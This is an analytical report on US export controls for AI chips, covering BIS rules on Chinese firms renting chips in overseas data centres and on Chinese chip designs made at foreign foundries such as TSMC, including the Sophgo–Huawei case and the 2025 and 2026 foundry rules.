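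A customer might also rent 700 H100s at each of several data centres. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster explains that these are data centres networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Separate providers with no such links would presumably each have their own allowance, but renting from several of them would suit running finished models much better than training a large one.

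The rule also requires operators and exporters to check customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. This should help with cases like the company with three Malaysian directors. However, the licence requirement still depends on where the customer's head office or ultimate parent is. A Chinese minority stake therefore warrants investigation, but the rule sets no percentage at which it becomes decisive.

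BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. This is a large concession to companies like ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. The exemption's limits are hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. A data centre operator would need to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

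Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty suggests that BIS is less confident of its power over chips already in place than over new shipments. Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes disputable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, so operators can't assume that their past rentals were lawful.

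BIS will review applications case by case, so it could refuse nearly all of them or approve them as readily as it approved H200s for China itself. It may also have to decide whether ByteDance and Tencent can rent abroad the kind of chip it has already licensed them to buy.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step against loopholes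 that China had exploited for years.

Chinese companies still appear to be able to rent chips located in the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, so a rule about exports and transfers abroad does not cover it, and a Chinese company that rents it from Shenzhen is only using a service. Closing this route would probably require the power over remote access that the House voted in January to give BIS. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute.

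## Chinese chip designs at foreign foundries

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent enough American chips can design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. TSMC is the obvious choice, because its processes are well ahead of those of China's SMIC. Since October 2022, TSMC has needed a US licence to send a Chinese customer any chip that falls under 3A090. But TSMC may not know how fast a chip is, because the customer designs it.

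### What a foundry knows

The customer sends the foundry a layout file, usually in GDS format, that records the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto a wafer.

To calculate TPP, the foundry would need to know how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much each does per cycle and how many cycles it runs per second. The layout shows where billions of transistors are but not what they are for, and the customer may not set the clock speed until it has tested the first chips. BIS accepted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it is hard to judge performance from a design file, and added that some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the file.

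Packaging makes it harder for a foundry to tell whether a chip is over the limit. A foundry often ships bare dies to another company, which mounts them in a package, sometimes with memory or further dies. Each further die adds to the chip's TPP, and the foundry may never see the finished package. It knows for certain only the process it used, the size of the die, the number of wafers and the name on the order. It relies on the customer for the rest, and the customer has a reason to lie if the chip is over the limit.

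### The control on design files

A design file for a controlled chip is also controlled. If a Chinese company creates the file with American design software, the foreign direct product rule brings it under US law, and the company needs a BIS licence to send it from Beijing to TSMC in Taiwan. The company needs the licence even before the foundry has made anything, and regardless of where the finished chips will go.

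The 2022 rule covered files from companies headquartered in China or Macau. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this to every company that fails the headquarters test, which added the other arms-embargoed countries. Few of the added countries have companies that can design such a chip, so the extension probably affected few orders. The licence requirement applies only when the file leaves, or moves within, Macau or an embargoed country, so a file that a Chinese company's engineers finish in Singapore and send straight to Taiwan seems to fall outside it.

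The larger weakness is that a design file needs a licence only if the chip it describes is fast enough, and the foundry still has to determine whether it is.

### Warning sign 19

BIS added a test that a foundry can do with information it already has. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask more questions before going ahead. Red flag 19, in force since 17 November 2023, applies when a foundry that makes advanced chips knows that it is making a product for a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and that the product will have both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

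The foundry can count the transistors in two ways. The quick way is to multiply the transistor density of the process by the area of the die. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, by a widely used estimate. Nvidia's A100 and the BR100, an AI chip from the Shanghai company Biren, both use that process, and both companies have published their real transistor counts:

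| Chip | Area (mm²) | Quick estimate (billions) | Real count (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 826 | 75.2 | 54.2 |
| BR100, one die | 537 | 48.9 | 38.5 |
| BR100, both dies | 1,074 | 97.7 | 77 |

The quick estimate overstates the transistor count, by 39% for the A100, because designers never pack a whole die as tightly as the process allows. BIS chose this estimate because it runs high. If the result is below 50 billion, the foundry can stop there. Otherwise, it can use standard design software to count the transistors in the GDS file.

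Packages with several dies complicate the count. One BR100 die is under the limit by either method, but the finished chip has two and is far over it. BIS therefore told foundries to add up all the dies they make for a package if they know it will contain more than one. A foundry doesn't have to count dies that another foundry makes, so a designer could in principle split an order between TSMC and Samsung. That would be expensive, because their processes differ and the designer would have to lay out the chip twice.

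When Sign 19 is present, the foundry can ask the customer for more information and can still go ahead with the sale if it establishes that the chip is outside the controls. If it can't establish this, it can apply to BIS for a licence, though BIS encouraged foundries to try to resolve the doubt themselves first.

The sign misses many controlled chips. Nvidia's L4 is in the stricter tier but has only 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM, so a Chinese copy of it would meet neither condition. The L40S has over 76 billion transistors but uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. BIS's explanation of the sign includes companies whose ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, but the regulation mentions only the company's own headquarters. On a literal reading, the sign therefore doesn't cover an order from a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

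### Biren and Moore Threads

On the day it released the 2023 rule, BIS also added Biren and Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics chips, to the Entity List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the 13 additions are two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, and foundries now need a licence to ship to them.

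The listing applies regardless of a chip's performance, so TSMC doesn't need to calculate that performance. This matters for a company like Biren, which in 2022 reportedly lowered the stated link speed of the BR100 from 640 to 576 GB/s to get under the old limit. It matters even more for Moore Threads, whose S80 graphics card has 22 billion transistors and no HBM and so would not have triggered sign 19.

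But a listing covers only the companies that BIS has identified. It doesn't affect a company that BIS hasn't heard of, or one that orders on behalf of somebody else, until BIS finds out.

### Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for it. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose order matched the die. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, denied any business with Huawei.

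In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and wrote of "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024 (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

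Each die has a TPP of roughly 6,000, so two million of them have about the same peak arithmetic performance as 750,000 H100s. That is more than five times the median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Huawei will have got less than this out of the dies, because it lost some in packaging and needed HBM for every finished chip. Even so, China seems to have gained far more computing power through foreign foundries than through smuggled chips.

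It is doubtful whether sign 19 would have stopped the orders. TSMC filled some of them before the sign existed, and for the later ones the transistor count depends on the method. The 910B's processor die measures about 665 square millimetres, for which the quick estimate gives 60.5 billion transistors. That is over the limit, but the foundry would then move on to the second method. Huawei hasn't published the real count, but the die would have about 44 billion transistors at the A100's density and about 48 billion at the BR100's. A careful foundry could therefore have counted the transistors and concluded that a single die was under the limit.

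The second condition is no better. The committee's letter describes the exports as unpackaged dies, so TSMC may not have known that anyone would add HBM. However, an engineer who studied the layout could probably have recognised the HBM connections along the edges of the die.

The commercial warning signs were stronger than the technical one. A fairly small designer was ordering millions of very large dies on an advanced process, and TSMC could have asked who would buy them all.

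The case led the US government to order TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on its 7-nanometre process or anything more advanced, according to Reuters. In January 2025 BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List, as one of 16 companies it listed partly because of the risk of diversion to Huawei, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* reported. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but BIS does not appear to have announced one by the end of 2026.

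### The January 2025 foundry rule

BIS's main response was to reverse the burden of proof. Under the foundry rule of 16 January 2025, BIS presumes that a logic chip falls in the stricter tier, 3A090.a, if the foundry made it on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. BIS also presumes that the chip is for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, without this second presumption, a customer could claim the exclusion for chips that have a TPP below 4800 and aren't meant for data centres.

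A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries count as authorised if they have no Chinese parent and let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
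- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 approved firms can package the chip and make the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. A chip like the L4, with 35.8 billion, might therefore pass in a few years.

BIS kept only the quick method of counting transistors, which multiplies density by area, so a customer can't use the design file to get a lower figure. On TSMC's 7-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors correspond to a die of about 330 square millimetres, half the size of the 910B's. Sophgo's dies would clearly have failed the test, and because Sophgo is Chinese, it couldn't have qualified as an authorised designer either.

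Transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance, since a large processor for ordinary servers can have as many transistors as an AI chip and do a fraction of the arithmetic. But BIS said it chose this measure because the foundry can check the process and the die area without trusting anyone. After Sophgo it is hard to argue with that choice, because a more accurate test is of little use if the only party who can supply the figures is trying to get around it.

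The 30-billion-transistor limit did not affect most consumer chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor made on a 3-nanometre process, has 19 billion transistors. A single die made on a 16-nanometre process can't hold 30 billion, because it would have to be larger than a lithography machine can print.

Some AI chips could still stay within the transistor limit. A 7-nanometre die of 329 square millimetres, with the same arithmetic performance per square millimetre as the 910B, would have a TPP of almost 3,000 and a density of 9. That would put it well inside the stricter tier, but it would meet the transistor limit, so the foundry would again rely on the customer's figures.

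Front companies could also still try the first route. A designer in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner could call itself authorised simply by meeting the location test and agreeing to the reports. BIS meant to tighten this after 13 April 2026 by requiring such designers to have applied for approval. The application would serve as a stopgap for 180 days. BIS (2026) then moved the date to 31 December.

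### Doubts about whether the rule applied

The foundry rule determines how to classify a chip, but whether the chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. For most of the world, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. A foundry could therefore argue that it could send unpackaged dies to an unknown designer in, say, Malaysia without a licence, even if BIS presumed that the dies were controlled.

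Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, read the law that way and considered it a serious gap, according to Quartz (2026). In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the requirement still applied to foundries, adding that many in the industry already seemed to assume it did. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that BIS had said it would not enforce the foundry rule, but the May 2025 announcement was about the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's extension of the deadline in April 2026 also suggests that it considered the foundry rule in force.

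### The November 2026 change

The November 2026 rule that restricted rentals also tightened the foundry rule. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

TSMC's Chinese customers were affected immediately. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer got a US licence. Until then, TSMC could approve some Chinese designs after checking their computing power and other technical features itself. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using its 7-nanometre process. They will now generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without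 HBM or advanced packaging, which rules out a competitive AI chip.

TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. If it had run these checks on Sophgo in 2023, it might have asked where the dies were going.

The change mostly affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that it threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. Nobody could build a single-die rival to the H100 on a 16-nanometre process, so blocking a television chip adds little to US security. BIS could readily grant licences for such chips, but it would have to process the applications one by one, and the designers can't sell the chips while they wait. Some will move to SMIC, where they may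 compete with Huawei for the same limited advanced capacity.
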